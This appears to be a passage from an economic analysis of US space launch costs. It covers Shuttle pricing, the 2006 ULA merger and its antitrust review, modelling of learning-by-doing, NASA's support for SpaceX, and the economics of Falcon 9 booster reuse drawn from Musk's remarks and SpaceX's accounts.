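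Private firms could take over the expendable rockets, but they had to compete with a Shuttle that NASA sold to customers below cost. The White House's *Commercialization of Expendable Launch Vehicles* (1983) offered them access to government launch sites but kept NASA's existing Shuttle pricing through fiscal year 1988. NASA was charging $38 million for a whole flight, in 1982 dollars, a price it had set in 1977 when it expected many more flights. The price for 1986 to 1988 was $71 million, still well below full cost. Hanushek warned that pricing at marginal cost would probably eliminate the American expendable rockets. If NASA charged the full cost, which remained high, the Shuttle would lose all but a few specialised commercial payloads.

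Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. About 90 commercial satellites were then due to fly on the Shuttle, 44 of them under firm contracts, according to CSR's *Reagan Orders New Commercial Launch Policy, Asks For Fourth Orbiter* (1986), an article in a newsletter on private spaceflight. In August 1986 Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites and build a replacement orbiter (White House, 1986). The Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988.

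The case for the new orbiter also depended on how often it would fly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared it with buying expendable rockets at $60 million each. Each rocket could carry 40% of a Shuttle load, so launching a full load on expendables cost $150 million, compared with $65 million for an extra Shuttle flight. The orbiter itself cost $2.2 billion, so at a saving of $85 million per flight it needed 26 flights to break even before interest. With discounting, the CBO found expendables slightly cheaper at three flights a year through 2000 and the orbiter cheaper at four. The comparison favoured the orbiter because it left out the fixed costs that NASA was already paying for the rest of the fleet.

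The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 254*, issued that December, ended the policy of relying mainly on the Shuttle. The government would use both Shuttles and expendable rockets, and design critical payloads to fly on either. NASA could carry a commercial or foreign satellite only if the satellite needed a crew or served national security or foreign policy. Its contracts for other such satellites had to end by 1995. According to Su and colleagues, Reagan told agencies in February 1988 to encourage private launch services as far as possible, but without direct federal subsidy.

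Ariane and the American rockets that the Shuttle was meant to replace benefited most. The Air Force helped revive the Delta, Atlas and Titan by ordering new launchers for its own satellites. Start-ups had hoped to benefit too, but none of the new rockets that CSR listed in 1986 reached orbit.

The Shuttle's record shows that reuse alone does not explain SpaceX's later dominance. For five years the Shuttle had reusable hardware, government payloads and subsidised prices, but still cost more per kilogram than the rockets it was meant to replace. Reuse could still be an important part of the explanation if a rocket needs little work between flights and has enough payloads to fly often, as was true of the Falcon 9.

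## United Launch Alliance: a monopoly the US government allowed, and the rival it paid for

After the Challenger accident, the US government went back to launching its satellites on Atlas, Delta and Titan rockets. In 1994 it started the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle (EELV) programme to replace these rockets with cheaper, more reliable ones. The programme produced Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV, which both entered service in 2002. In 2006 the government let the two companies merge their launch businesses into a monopoly, United Launch Alliance (ULA). Over the next decade it also paid for much of the rise of SpaceX, which broke the monopoly.

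The number of firms able to launch large American government satellites therefore went from two to one and back to two. The government was the main buyer throughout and contributed to both changes.

### Two rockets and too few launches

Commercial demand for launches fell when the dot-com bubble burst, which left both new rockets dependent on the government. Su and colleagues count 17 commercial launches for the Atlas V between 2002 and 2023, and two for the Delta IV. The government gave the companies extra contracts of $500 million for development and infrastructure, but they still competed hard for the remaining launches. Prosecutors charged two Boeing employees, both formerly of Lockheed Martin, with industrial espionage. Lockheed Martin sued Boeing under antitrust and racketeering laws, and Boeing countersued.

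In May 2005 the two companies announced they would stop competing and form ULA. Kovacic (2020), in *Competition Policy Retrospective*, recounts their reasons. They expected to save the government $100 million to $150 million a year by cutting duplicate staff and facilities. They also argued that launching rockets safely takes practice, and that two teams sharing a shrinking number of launches would each get too little of it. Kovacic voted for the merger as a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce antitrust law, so he is not a neutral source, though he does criticise parts of the decision.

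National space policy required the government to maintain two separate rocket families, so that a failure in one would not leave the military unable to launch. To sustain both, the Pentagon planned a scheme called Buy 3, under which it would divide launches between the companies without competitive bidding and reimburse their costs. It would also pay them nearly $550 million a year for infrastructure.

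### Why the merger went through

The FTC's staff thought the merger was probably illegal. Moiseyev (2006) explained in a letter to the Pentagon, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, that a new rocket would take many years and more than a billion dollars to develop. Even then, the government would hesitate to use it. Government satellites cost about $1 billion each and took about five years to build, so the government bought launches only from firms with a record of success. Moiseyev named SpaceX as a possible entrant but did not expect it to make a difference soon.

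The staff also saw some value in competition under Buy 3, since the Pentagon could still give more launches to whichever company performed better. Buy 3 was due to end in 2011, after which the government might have bargained with two rivals, or even held a contest between them if it decided that one rocket family was enough. A merger would remove these options. Moiseyev accepted that a merger might save money but doubted that a monopolist would pass on much of the savings.

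The Pentagon largely agreed about the danger. In a letter to the FTC that August, which Kovacic quotes, it acknowledged that prices might rise and innovation might slow, and said the promised savings were not enough to justify the loss of competition. But it considered reliability more important. It concluded from launch records going back to 1973 that each team was launching so rarely that its expected failure rate was "statistically unacceptable".

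This put the FTC in a weak position. In 1992 it had stopped a merger of the only two American makers of tank ammunition, but only after an Army witness declined to support the merger in court. This time the Pentagon would have testified for the companies, and Kovacic and most of his colleagues expected to lose. Even a win might not have preserved competition, because the Pentagon could have tried to get the two-family rule relaxed so it could buy from a single company.

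The commissioners approved the merger 5–0 in October 2006. The FTC said the deal was likely to cause "significant anticompetitive harm", but none of its conditions was meant to restore competition between the two rockets. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, and its parents' satellite divisions had to give rival launch companies equal consideration. ULA and both parents also had to protect competitors' confidential information. Kovacic and two colleagues wrote in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2007) that the government should normally keep at least two suppliers of every weapon system. They made an exception because splitting a small number of launches could leave neither team proficient.

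The FTC also asked the Pentagon and NASA to help new launch companies compete. Both agencies promised orally to try, but the FTC did not write the promises into its order. Elon Musk had visited the commissioners and, according to Kovacic, asked for conditions that would help SpaceX win government contracts rather than for a ban on the merger. SpaceX had not yet reached orbit, and the FTC concluded in its published analysis that new entry was unlikely to undo the harm.

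### How public money brought SpaceX in

NASA did the most to make that forecast wrong. To supply the International Space Station after the Shuttle retired, it invited private companies to develop, own and operate the vehicles. One contract gave SpaceX $396 million towards development. Musk had put about $100 million of his own money into the company.

SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights. The fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when SpaceX had almost run out of cash. Musk later said another failure would have ended the company. After that success, NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the station on the much larger Falcon 9. In 2014 NASA also awarded contracts to carry astronauts, worth $2.6 billion to SpaceX and $4.2 billion to Boeing. SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020, before Boeing did.

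NASA could have used Russia's Soyuz rockets for station flights, and they were reliable and fairly cheap, so part of what it paid SpaceX was for creating a new American supplier. Su and colleagues say the cargo contracts financed a significant portion of the Falcon 9's development. SpaceX probably would not have survived 2008 without the second contract, although private investors might have stepped in after a successful flight.

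The military was slower to open its market. In 2013 the Pentagon agreed to buy 35 booster cores from ULA in one block (most Atlas V and Delta IV rockets use one core, and the heaviest Delta IV uses three). The next year SpaceX challenged contracts the Air Force had awarded without competition, and Kovacic thinks this led the Air Force to put more launches out to bid. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 for national security launches in May 2015, nearly nine years after the FTC's decision.

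SpaceX won its first Air Force contract in 2016, to launch a GPS satellite for $83 million, about 40% less than ULA had previously charged. ULA then cut the price of the Atlas V by about a third. It was also developing a cheaper rocket, the Vulcan, to replace both the Atlas V and the Delta IV. The government also helped fund the Vulcan, committing about $1.2 billion by 2018. Competition was one reason for the new rocket. Another was that the Atlas V used Russian engines, whose use Congress had restricted after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014.

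### A model of buying from firms that learn

ULA made 140 launches without a failure from its founding to July 2020. This record appears to support the merger, but Boeing and Lockheed Martin might have done equally well apart. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the merger, but Su and colleagues tried to estimate it with a model of the American government launch market from 2002 to 2023.

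In the model, the government has 20 chances a year to buy a launch. Each time, the companies bid, and the government chooses one or decides not to launch. Each rocket has a level of know-how that tends to rise when it flies and fade when it doesn't, falling by about half in a year without a sale. A flight by either of ULA's two rockets can raise the know-how of both.

Know-how lowers the cost of the next launch:

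c = exp(γ − g × ln K + σz)

Here c is the cost per kilogram of capacity, and K is the rocket's know-how, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 15. γ sets the basic cost of the design, and g is the rate of learning. The last term is a random shock, z, scaled by σ, because some launches cost more than others. Su and colleagues set g at 0.234, so each doubling of know-how multiplies cost by 2^(−0.234), or 0.85. For the Atlas V, the average cost falls from about $16,600 per kilogram at the lowest level of know-how to $8,800 at the highest. These figures, and the other model values and prices per kilogram below, are in 2010 dollars.

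Know-how also makes a rocket more attractive to the government, because rockets with more recent flights fail less often, by about a third for each doubling. Governments could have skewed that result by giving their hardest missions to particular rockets, but Su and colleagues found much the same effect when they also modelled how governments chose rockets. In the American market, they estimate that doubling know-how raises what the government will pay for a typical launch by about $25 million.

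In the model, the government may pay more than a launch is worth today because the flight will make later ones cheaper and safer. Companies may also bid below cost to gain experience. A monopolist has a stronger reason to do this, since no rival can take the later sales. When both rockets are inexperienced, the monopolist charges about $12,800 per kilogram and competing firms charge $14,700, both below the average cost of $16,600. Once both rockets are experienced, the monopolist charges more than competing firms, about $12,300 compared with $11,200.

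The cost estimates deserve less confidence than the reliability estimates. The companies don't publish their costs, so Su and colleagues took the learning rate from NASA's figures for aerospace manufacturing. They inferred the rest from prices and purchases, assuming that each company bid to maximise its long-run profit.

### Did the merger help the government?

According to the model, it did. The table compares the market in 2016 with three alternatives. The last two columns show what the launches are worth to the government and what the business is worth to the companies over the long run, in present terms.

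| Market | Average price per kg | Government launches a year | Value to government | Value to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger in 2006, as happened | $10,630 | 8.6 | $8.65 billion | $5.24 billion |
| No merger | $10,110 | 3.8 | $6.20 billion | $0.66 billion |
| Government keeps only the Atlas V | $10,180 | 2.7 | $5.89 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Monopoly without shared learning | $10,170 | 2.9 | $6.06 billion | $0.65 billion |

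Without the merger, prices would have been about 5% lower, but the government would have bought fewer than half as many launches. Each rocket would have flown rarely, stayed expensive to build and failed more often. The merger left the government $2.45 billion better off, and the companies gained even more.

The result depends on the two rocket programmes learning from each other. If each had learned only from its own experience, the monopoly would have been slightly worse for the government than competition. Su and colleagues have some evidence of shared learning. ULA moved production of both rockets into one plant in Alabama, and flights by one family seem to have improved the reliability of the other. The model also predicts too few launches after the merger if it leaves out shared learning. But Tory Bruno, who later ran ULA, said the two rockets' staffs "didn't really mix all that much".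 Kovacic now thinks the FTC and the Pentagon should have been more sceptical that two such bitter rivals would integrate well.

Experience alone probably doesn't account for ULA's record either. Su and colleagues' reliability estimates imply an expected 3.7 failures across 122 of its Atlas V and Delta IV launches, which would make the chance of having none about one in forty. Some of the gap may come from how failure is defined, since Su and colleagues count a launch as failed if it leaves its payload in the wrong orbit. But ULA's engineering and caution probably also helped.

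The model may also be wrong about what would have happened without the merger. In the model, the government cancels launches when rockets are expensive and unreliable. But the Pentagon had planned to divide launches between the two companies under Buy 3 and to pay for their infrastructure. It also had billion-dollar satellites that took years to build, and leaving them on the ground would have been costly. If the government would have bought nearly as many launches either way, much of the merger's estimated benefit disappears.

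The model also matches prices poorly. In Su and colleagues' data, the average price rose 34% after the merger, from about $8,200 per kilogram to $11,000. The model produces an increase of only 8%, from $9,700 to $10,500. It may therefore understate how much ULA used its market power, although other things changed too, including how the Pentagon wrote its contracts. These prices also leave out the government's separate payments for infrastructure.

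A rough calculation can compare the value of this reliability with the higher prices. Halving the experience behind those 122 launches would have added about 1.5 expected failures, according to the reliability estimates. At $1 billion per satellite, avoiding them was worth about $1.5 billion, or $12 million a launch. For a typical rocket with a capacity of 15 tonnes, a price increase of about $800 per kilogram would cancel that benefit. In the model, the merger raised prices by about $500 per kilogram, less than the reliability was worth. But the whole observed increase was about $2,800. If the merger caused even a third of it, the government paid more for reliability than the avoided satellite losses were worth, unless delays to its missions would have been very costly.

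### What central control would have had to cost

The model also simulates a government that controls both rockets and pays only what each launch costs to produce. With costs unchanged, the government would have bought about 17 launches a year, which would have kept know-how high for both rockets. The government's long-run value would have been $19.2 billion, compared with $13.9 billion for the government and companies together in the actual market.

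State programmes may be less efficient, so Su and colleagues raised the assumed cost of production under government control until its advantage disappeared, at an increase of just over 38%. At 50%, the government would have bought almost no launches, and the programme would have lost nearly all its value.

The Shuttle would have been well past that point. Su and colleagues put its cost at about $450 million a launch, nearly four times the cost of an Atlas V launch with similar lift, though the Shuttle also carried a crew. The 38% figure comes from comparing central control only with a ULA monopoly before SpaceX arrived, and it excludes the fixed costs of running two rocket families.

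The government might also have done better against ULA's monopoly by committing to judge each bid only on its current price and reliability. ULA would have had to lower its prices to keep sales, and the government's long-run value would have risen from $8.7 billion to $11.4 billion. With two competing companies, the same policy would have hurt the government, because neither rocket would have flown often enough to improve. A buyer that wants to keep several suppliers may therefore have to give each of them enough work to learn from.

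### What SpaceX's entry changed

Su and colleagues compared the actual competition between ULA and SpaceX from 2017 onward with a scenario in which SpaceX never entered the market. They also modeled a scenario in which SpaceX launched only for the government and had to start with a Falcon 9 that lacked flight experience. Values are again long-run totals in present terms, and launch figures are averages for 2017–23.

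| | ULA and SpaceX | ULA alone | SpaceX limited to government launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government launches a year by ULA | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Government launches a year by SpaceX | 8.4 | none | 8.1 |
| Value to government | $20.7 billion | $12.8 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Value to ULA | $0.3 billion | $16.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Value to SpaceX | $3.4 billion | none | $1.5 billion |
| ULA's chance of introducing a cheaper rocket in 2017 | 14% | 6% | 18% |

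SpaceX's entry was worth about $7.8 billion to the government and nearly wiped out the value of ULA's business. ULA lost more than the government and SpaceX gained combined, so in the model, much of the government's benefit was money that a monopolist would otherwise have kept. SpaceX's value in the table covers only government launches, not commercial customers or Starlink.

The model suggests that SpaceX would have won almost as many government launches over the seven years without its other launches. It would have had to bid below cost at first, because the Falcon 9 would have started with higher costs and a shorter record. SpaceX's main advantage was the low basic cost of the Falcon 9's design, partly because its boosters could be recovered. The other launches mostly made the rocket a better purchase, adding about $2.7 billion in value for the government.

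Competition roughly doubled ULA's chance of introducing a new rocket. A secure monopolist has profits to lose by replacing its old rockets, but SpaceX had already taken most of ULA's profits. The probabilities depend on assumptions about how often ULA could start a new rocket and what it would cost. Su and colleagues based the cost on published estimates averaging $16.5 billion for four rockets, including the Vulcan. They also assumed ULA could replace its rockets immediately, whereas the Vulcan took years and received its military certification only in 2025.

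The model cannot show whether NASA's support was necessary, because it treats SpaceX's arrival as an unexpected outside event. If the support was necessary, the results suggest it was a good investment. The $7.8 billion gain is about four times the roughly $2 billion in the first two NASA contracts, and NASA also received cargo deliveries for most of that money. However, the comparison favors NASA because it includes only the company that succeeded. In 2006 few people expected SpaceX to succeed, and Musk later said he had given it about a 10% chance of reaching orbit.

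### Who kept the savings

By 2023 the two companies charged the military almost the same price per kilogram of capacity. ULA won contracts for 11 future missions on the Vulcan at an average of $3,293 per kilogram, while the Falcon 9's price was $3,317. Both prices were about 70% below the average during ULA's monopoly.

The Falcon 9 probably costs SpaceX far less than that. The model's estimates imply a production cost of about $800 per kilogram, or $12 million for a rocket with 15 tonnes of capacity. SpaceX's margin in the model is 77% of its price, though part of that has to cover development, launch sites and other fixed costs. Still, SpaceX had room to charge less, but little reason to do so while its price matched or beat ULA's.

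On these figures, the gap between ULA's old price and the Falcon 9's production cost is about $10,200 per kilogram. The government received about three quarters of it through lower prices, and SpaceX kept the rest.

The government's real share was probably smaller, because it buys launches rather than kilograms. American government payloads to low orbit averaged about 5 tonnes in Su and colleagues' data, while the main American rockets could lift 13 tonnes on average. Extra capacity lowers the price per kilogram even if the satellite doesn't need it. SpaceX's first GPS launch cost the Air Force 40% less than ULA's earlier price, well short of 70%. The next one, in 2017, cost $96.5 million, a saving of about 30%. In 2018 the Air Force bought three more for $290 million, almost the same price each.

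The Vulcan's price is harder to interpret. ULA agreed to it before the rocket had flown, and may have accepted a thin margin to stay in business. Su and colleagues could not estimate the Vulcan's costs, so they assumed that the basic design was as cheap as the Falcon 9's. If the Vulcan costs more to build, the matching prices mean SpaceX earns much more per launch than ULA does. SpaceX could then lower its price if ULA became a stronger rival, or spend the extra profit on something else.

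## Falcon 9: how recovering boosters changed the cost of launch

The Falcon 9 started in June 2010 as a cheap expendable rocket. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017, so it competed for almost seven years without reusing a booster. Both the cheap design and the later reuse contributed to SpaceX's dominance. The design lowered the price customers paid, while reuse mostly lowered SpaceX's own costs and let it launch far more often.

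### How a booster comes back

The booster's nine engines burn for about two and a half minutes. They shut down when the rocket is some 65 to 70 km up and travelling at a little over 2 km per second. The upper stage then separates and carries the payload to orbit. The booster coasts upwards while small gas jets turn it around so that its engines point forward.

If the payload is light, three engines then fire to send the booster back towards the launch site. With a heavy payload there isn't enough propellant for that, so SpaceX stations a ship about 600 km out to sea, near where the booster would come down anyway. In either case, three engines fire as the booster meets thicker air, slowing it to prevent heat damage. From there, four grid-shaped fins steer it and air resistance does most of the braking.

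The landing burn takes up the last half minute of the flight and usually uses one engine. Even at its lowest setting, that engine's thrust exceeds the nearly empty booster's weight, so the booster can't hover. Its computer has to time the burn so that the speed reaches zero just as the legs touch down, about eight and a half minutes after launch. Crews then take the booster to a hangar, inspect it, replace worn parts and attach a new upper stage. SpaceX also recovers the fairing, the shell that protects the payload during the climb, but discards the upper stage on every flight.

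SpaceX learned to land boosters cheaply by practising on ones that had already finished their paid work. Two reached the landing ship in early 2015 and crashed, at no cost to customers. The first successful landing was on land, during Falcon 9's twentieth flight, and the first on a ship followed in April 2016. NASA could not practise this way with the Shuttle, because every test of a landing from orbit put a crew and an orbiter at risk.

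SpaceX built the current version of the booster to fly at least ten times without major refurbishment (Space Daily, *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal*, 2026). By early October 2026, the record was 37 flights (Mogg, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*, 2026). In its registration filing, SpaceX claimed 34 reflights of one booster by the end of March. That figure must include the booster's first flight, because no booster made a 35th flight until 8 June (Pearlman, *Watch SpaceX set new rocket reuse record with 35th launch*, 2026).

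The booster that flew in June, B1067, had first flown in June 2021, so it averaged 54 days between launches. The shortest gap between launches for any Shuttle orbiter was also 54 days. But an orbiter came back at 7.8 km per second, and a Falcon 9 booster separates at less than a third of that speed. Each kilogram of the booster therefore has about a twelfth as much energy to lose, which is a large part of why the booster needs less repair.

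Recovering the booster reduces the Falcon 9's payload. The heaviest loads it has carried while landing the booster on a ship are about 17.5 tonnes, roughly a quarter less than the 23 tonnes it can lift when the booster is discarded. The Shuttle gave up far more payload because its wings and heat shield went all the way to orbit, where each kilogram of them displaced a kilogram of cargo. The Falcon 9's legs and landing propellant go only as far as the booster does, so it takes several kilograms of them to displace one kilogram of payload.

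### A cheap rocket before a reusable one

The first Falcon 9, in 2010, had a list price of a little over $50 million and could lift about 10 tonnes, which makes about $5,000 per kilogram. That was more than 70% below the historical average of $18,500, and SpaceX had not yet recovered any boosters. SpaceX cites NASA for the claim that this rocket cut the cost of launch by 85%, to about $2,700 per kilogram. That figure is too low for the 2010 rocket because it comes from Jones's 2018 paper, which divided a list price of $62 million by a capacity of 22.8 tonnes, and both numbers belong to a later version.

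The savings came from design and manufacturing. The booster has nine engines of one type, and the upper stage uses a version of the same engine, so SpaceX could mass-produce a single design. It also made most of the parts itself. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the Falcon 9 in the agency's usual way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $300 million.

Customers and rivals both responded to SpaceX before it first landed a booster. According to press counts at the time, SpaceX won nine of the roughly 20 commercial launch contracts open to competition in 2014. That December, European governments approved Ariane 6, a cheaper replacement for their main rocket, and in April 2015 ULA announced the Vulcan. The governments and ULA knew that SpaceX was working on reuse, but they could not have been reacting to its success.

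SpaceX was slower to turn its orders into launches. The Falcon 9 flew six times in 2014, out of 92 orbital launch attempts worldwide, and eight times in 2016, out of 85. Accidents in 2015 and 2016 grounded it for months. In 2017 it flew 18 times, a fifth of the world's attempts. Five of those flights reused boosters, and without them SpaceX would still have made about 15% of the attempts.

The cheap expendable rocket made SpaceX a leading commercial provider, but the company was still launching far less than 80% of the world's mass to orbit. The step from 18 launches a year to 165 depended on reuse. According to SpaceX, 157 of the 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 used boosters that had flown before, so the company needed only eight new boosters, with 72 engines. Without reuse, it would have needed 165 boosters and 1,485 engines. SpaceX could have expanded its factories, but 165 boosters is more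 than twelve times the number of new ones it flew in 2017.

### Falcon 9 in the reuse formula

SpaceX doesn't publish the building, refurbishment and launch costs that the reuse formula calls for, but Musk has said enough for a rough estimate.

In 2018 Elon Musk said the booster made up about 60% of the cost of a new Falcon 9, the upper stage 20%, the fairing 10% and the launch itself 10%. In 2020 he told Aviation Week that an upper stage cost about $10 million, that refurbishing a booster cost about $1 million, and that one more flight of a used booster could cost as little as $15 million in total. If $10 million is 20% of the cost of a new Falcon 9, the total is about $50 million and the booster accounts for about $30 million of it.

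The table adds a share of the booster's $30 million to the $15 million for each flight. It leaves out fixed costs and assumes a full load of 23 tonnes for the expendable rocket and 17.5 tonnes for the recovered one.

| Flights per booster | Booster cost per flight | Total cost per flight | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expendable) | $30 million | $50 million | $2,170 |
| 2 | $15 million | $30 million | $1,710 |
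| 5 | $6 million | $21 million | $1,200 |
| 10 | $3 million | $18 million | $1,030 |
| 20 | $1.5 million | $16.5 million | $940 |
| 37 | $0.8 million | $15.8 million | $900 |

On these figures, the booster pays for itself on its second flight. Musk similarly wrote in 2020 that SpaceX was roughly even after two flights and ahead after three. He assumed a payload loss of up to 40%, and at 40% the formula gives a break-even point of exactly two flights.

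SpaceX also had to recover the cost of developing reuse, which Musk put at about $1 billion. Launching 17.5 tonnes would cost about $38 million at the expendable rate, against $16.5 million with a booster that flies 20 times. The saving of $21.5 million per flight would repay the development cost in 47 flights. SpaceX flew that many in less than four months at its 2025 launch rate, while NASA would have needed more than ten years at the Shuttle's average rate.

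Most of the saving comes from a booster's early flights. Flying each booster ten times cuts the cost per kilogram by more than half, but going from 20 flights to 37 saves less than $1 million per launch. By then, the new upper stage that each launch requires accounts for well over half of the remaining cost. Landing the same booster a fiftieth time would barely reduce that cost, which is why SpaceX designed Starship to recover both stages.

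Nearly all the estimate's inputs come from remarks Musk made years ago, and he had reason to make reuse sound cheap. His $15 million figure was also a best case. But the conclusion that reuse pays within a few flights doesn't depend on precise numbers. If refurbishment cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the booster would still break even on its third flight.

### Price, cost and accounts

Several figures circulate as "the cost of a Falcon 9", and they measure different things.

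| What the figure measures | Amount per launch |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's list price, 2026 | about $74 million |
| One more flight with a used booster, best case (Musk, 2020) | $15 million |
| Production cost implied by Su and colleagues' model, in 2025 dollars | about $18 million |
| Full cost, according to a SpaceX manager in 2020 | $28 million |
| Space segment's cost of revenue per customer launch, 2025 | $31 million |

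The list price is the only measure of what a launch costs a customer. At that price, a customer who filled a recoverable Falcon 9 would pay about $4,200 per kilogram, and one with a lighter satellite would pay more per kilogram. The list price was $62 million in 2016, before SpaceX had reflown a booster. It has since risen by about a fifth, less than inflation, so the real price has fallen by a little over a tenth, which is small compared with what reuse should have saved.

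Su and colleagues' figure is the only outside estimate in the table. It falls between Musk's and the manager's, which is encouraging, but none of the three is an audited cost.

Christopher Couluris, the manager, said his $28 million figure covered everything. It was $13 million higher than Musk's. If the difference was overhead spread over SpaceX's 26 launches in 2020, that overhead came to about $340 million a year. At 165 launches a year, the same overhead would be about $2 million per flight. Overhead has surely grown since, but a high launch rate reduces the Falcon 9's cost per flight, just as a low rate increased the Shuttle's.

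The last row comes from SpaceX's accounts. In 2025 the Space segment's cost of revenue, the direct cost of the services it sold, was $1,352 million. The segment flew 43 customer launches, which gives about $31 million each. The true average should be lower, because the total also covers Dragon crew and cargo capsules and work on government development contracts. However, the $31 million figure excludes research and administration, and it depends on how SpaceX divides shared costs between its customers and Starlink.

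The segment's costs exclude the cost of launching Starlink satellites, which appears in another segment's accounts, so dividing them by all 165 launches understates the cost per launch. The result is $8 million, less than Musk's figure for an upper stage alone.

### What the accounts show about reuse

The Space segment's cost of revenue fell from $1,669 million in 2023 to $1,541 million in 2024, while Falcon launches rose from 96 to 134. The cost fell again in 2025, to $1,352 million. The table lists SpaceX's stated reasons, with amounts in millions of dollars.

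| Reason for the change | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower depreciation as rockets fly more often | −80 | −240 |
| More launch costs moved to Starlink's accounts | −99 | −14 |
| Launch overhead | +77 | −11 |
| Write-downs of surplus parts | not given | +51 |
| Remainder | −26 | +25 |
| Total | −128 | −189 |

In 2024, moving costs to Starlink's accounts lowered the total by more than reuse did. Starlink's launches rose from 63 to 89 that year, so it took a larger part of the shared costs. The 2024 fall was therefore only partly an efficiency gain. In 2025, reuse was by far the largest reason for the fall, and lower depreciation came to $320 million over the two years.

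The formula's B/n term, a booster's building cost spread over its flights, appears in accounts as depreciation. SpaceX estimates how many flights a booster will make and charges an equal part of its cost to each one. A booster that cost $30 million and is expected to fly ten times adds $3 million to the cost of each flight. If SpaceX later raises its estimate to 20 flights, the charge per flight falls.

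The 2025 fall in depreciation works out at $5.6 million per customer launch, which is more than the formula gives for boosters already making ten or more flights. Some of the fall could come from Dragon capsules, which SpaceX depreciates in the same way, and some from older boosters whose cost it had already written off. SpaceX may also have first made cautious estimates of how long its boosters would last, in which case part of the saving occurred earlier and appeared in the accounts later.

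The $51 million in write-downs is a side effect of reuse. SpaceX attributes it mainly to lower demand for rocket and spacecraft parts, because it now builds so few new vehicles. Reuse therefore reduces learning-by-doing from repeated manufacture but adds learning from repeated flight and inspection.

SpaceX passed little of the saving on to customers in these years. It reports that its average price per launch stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025. The segment's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, rose from 53% in 2023 to 59% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Changes in other contracts also affected the margin, but the rise is consistent with costs falling faster than prices.

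The segment still reported an operating loss of $657 million in 2025 because it spent $3,004 million on Starship research and development. Without that spending, it would have had an operating profit of about $2.3 billion. Falcon 9's margins are helping to pay for Starship, its replacement, and a rival without such margins has to find the money elsewhere.

The accounts aren't enough to determine what one more Falcon 9 flight costs. *SpaceX IPO*, an analysis by the consultancy Analysys Mason (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026), also concludes that the filing leaves questions about cost structure open.

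### The industry's experience curve

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) is the fullest study of launch costs across the industry. It covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025 and more than 330 rocket configurations, and converts each rocket's cost into 2024 dollars per kilogram of capacity to low Earth orbit. The average cost fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025.

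They then estimated an experience curve, which relates an industry's average unit cost to its cumulative output:

log cₜ = θ + β × log Mₜ + εₜ

Here cₜ is the average cost per kilogram in year t, and Mₜ is the total capacity launched up to that year. θ sets the level of the curve, β sets its slope, and εₜ is the part the curve doesn't explain. Terzi and Nicoli found β to be about −0.34, so each doubling of cumulative capacity multiplies cost by 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79, a fall of 21% (21.2% using the unrounded slope). They report falls of 20.2% per doubling for solar panels between 1975 and 2019 and 15.5% for Atlantic freight after the arrival of steamships.

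The curve fits well, accounting for 79% of the variation in cost over the whole period and 95% since 2000. But it became steeper after the Cold War, with cost falling by about 44% per doubling, compared with 17% before.

A statistical test dated another acceleration to 2010, the Falcon 9's first year. Terzi and Nicoli link this to the rocket's partial reusability, and Terzi told Choi (2026), in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, that learning had sped up since the Falcon 9 and "the advent of reusability at scale". But SpaceX didn't land a booster until the end of 2015. If the 2010 date is right, the acceleration began with a cheap expendable design, and reuse can at most have sustained it.

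### A new design, then a shift of traffic

An industry's average cost can fall because each kind of rocket gets cheaper or because payload moves to rockets that were cheaper already. Terzi and Nicoli separated the two with a decomposition:

Δc = Σ s̄ᵢ × Δcᵢ + Σ c̄ᵢ × Δsᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost per kilogram of rocket family i, and sᵢ is its share of payload. The bars mark averages of the earlier and later periods. The first sum is the change due to costs changing within families, and the second is the change due to payload moving between them.

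Suppose an old rocket costs $10,000 per kilogram and carries 90% of payload, while a new one costs $3,000 and carries 10%. The average cost per kilogram is $9,300. Some years later, the old rocket costs $9,500 and carries 30%, and the new one costs $2,700 and carries 70%. The average is now $4,740. Of the $4,560 fall, $420 came from the rockets getting cheaper. The other $4,140, about 91%, came from customers switching to the new rocket.

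Terzi and Nicoli found that before 1995 the whole fall in cost came from switching between families, while costs within families rose. Since 1995, falling costs within families have also contributed, but less than switching. In a separate estimate, a family's cost fell by only about 6% with each doubling of its own cumulative payload, or 8% since the end of the Cold War.

That rate is too slow for experience alone to explain SpaceX's cost advantage. The Falcon 9 had flown 20 times by the end of 2015 and about 620 times by March 2026, which is nearly five doublings. At 8% per doubling, its cost would have fallen by about a third, yet the original design already cost over 70% less than the historical average on its first flight. The 8% rate is an average across rocket families, and Musk's figures suggest that the Falcon 9 did much better by adding reuse. But reuse was a major redesign, not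 the ordinary gain from building the same rocket again.

The industry's average cost therefore fell when a company or state introduced a much cheaper design and payloads then moved to it. A rival could not have closed the gap just by flying an older rocket more often. It would have needed a new design, as Europe and ULA concluded in 2014 and 2015.

The second step also concentrated the industry. When average cost falls mostly because payload moves to one cheap rocket, that rocket's market share rises too. Cheaper launch was therefore largely the same event as SpaceX's dominance rather than a separate cause of it.

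### How far to trust the curve

Terzi and Nicoli measured the capacity of rockets, not the payload they carried. The University of Cambridge used their data to report that the world launched about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, whereas BryceTech counted 2,712 tonnes of payload. At full expendable capacity, SpaceX's flights that year would account for 77% of the 4,900 tonnes, close to the 75% share that Terzi and Nicoli report for the company. They therefore seem to count every Falcon 9 as carrying a full expendable load. If the industry's total cost is right, the average cost per kilogram of payload carried was about $7,000, not $3,868.

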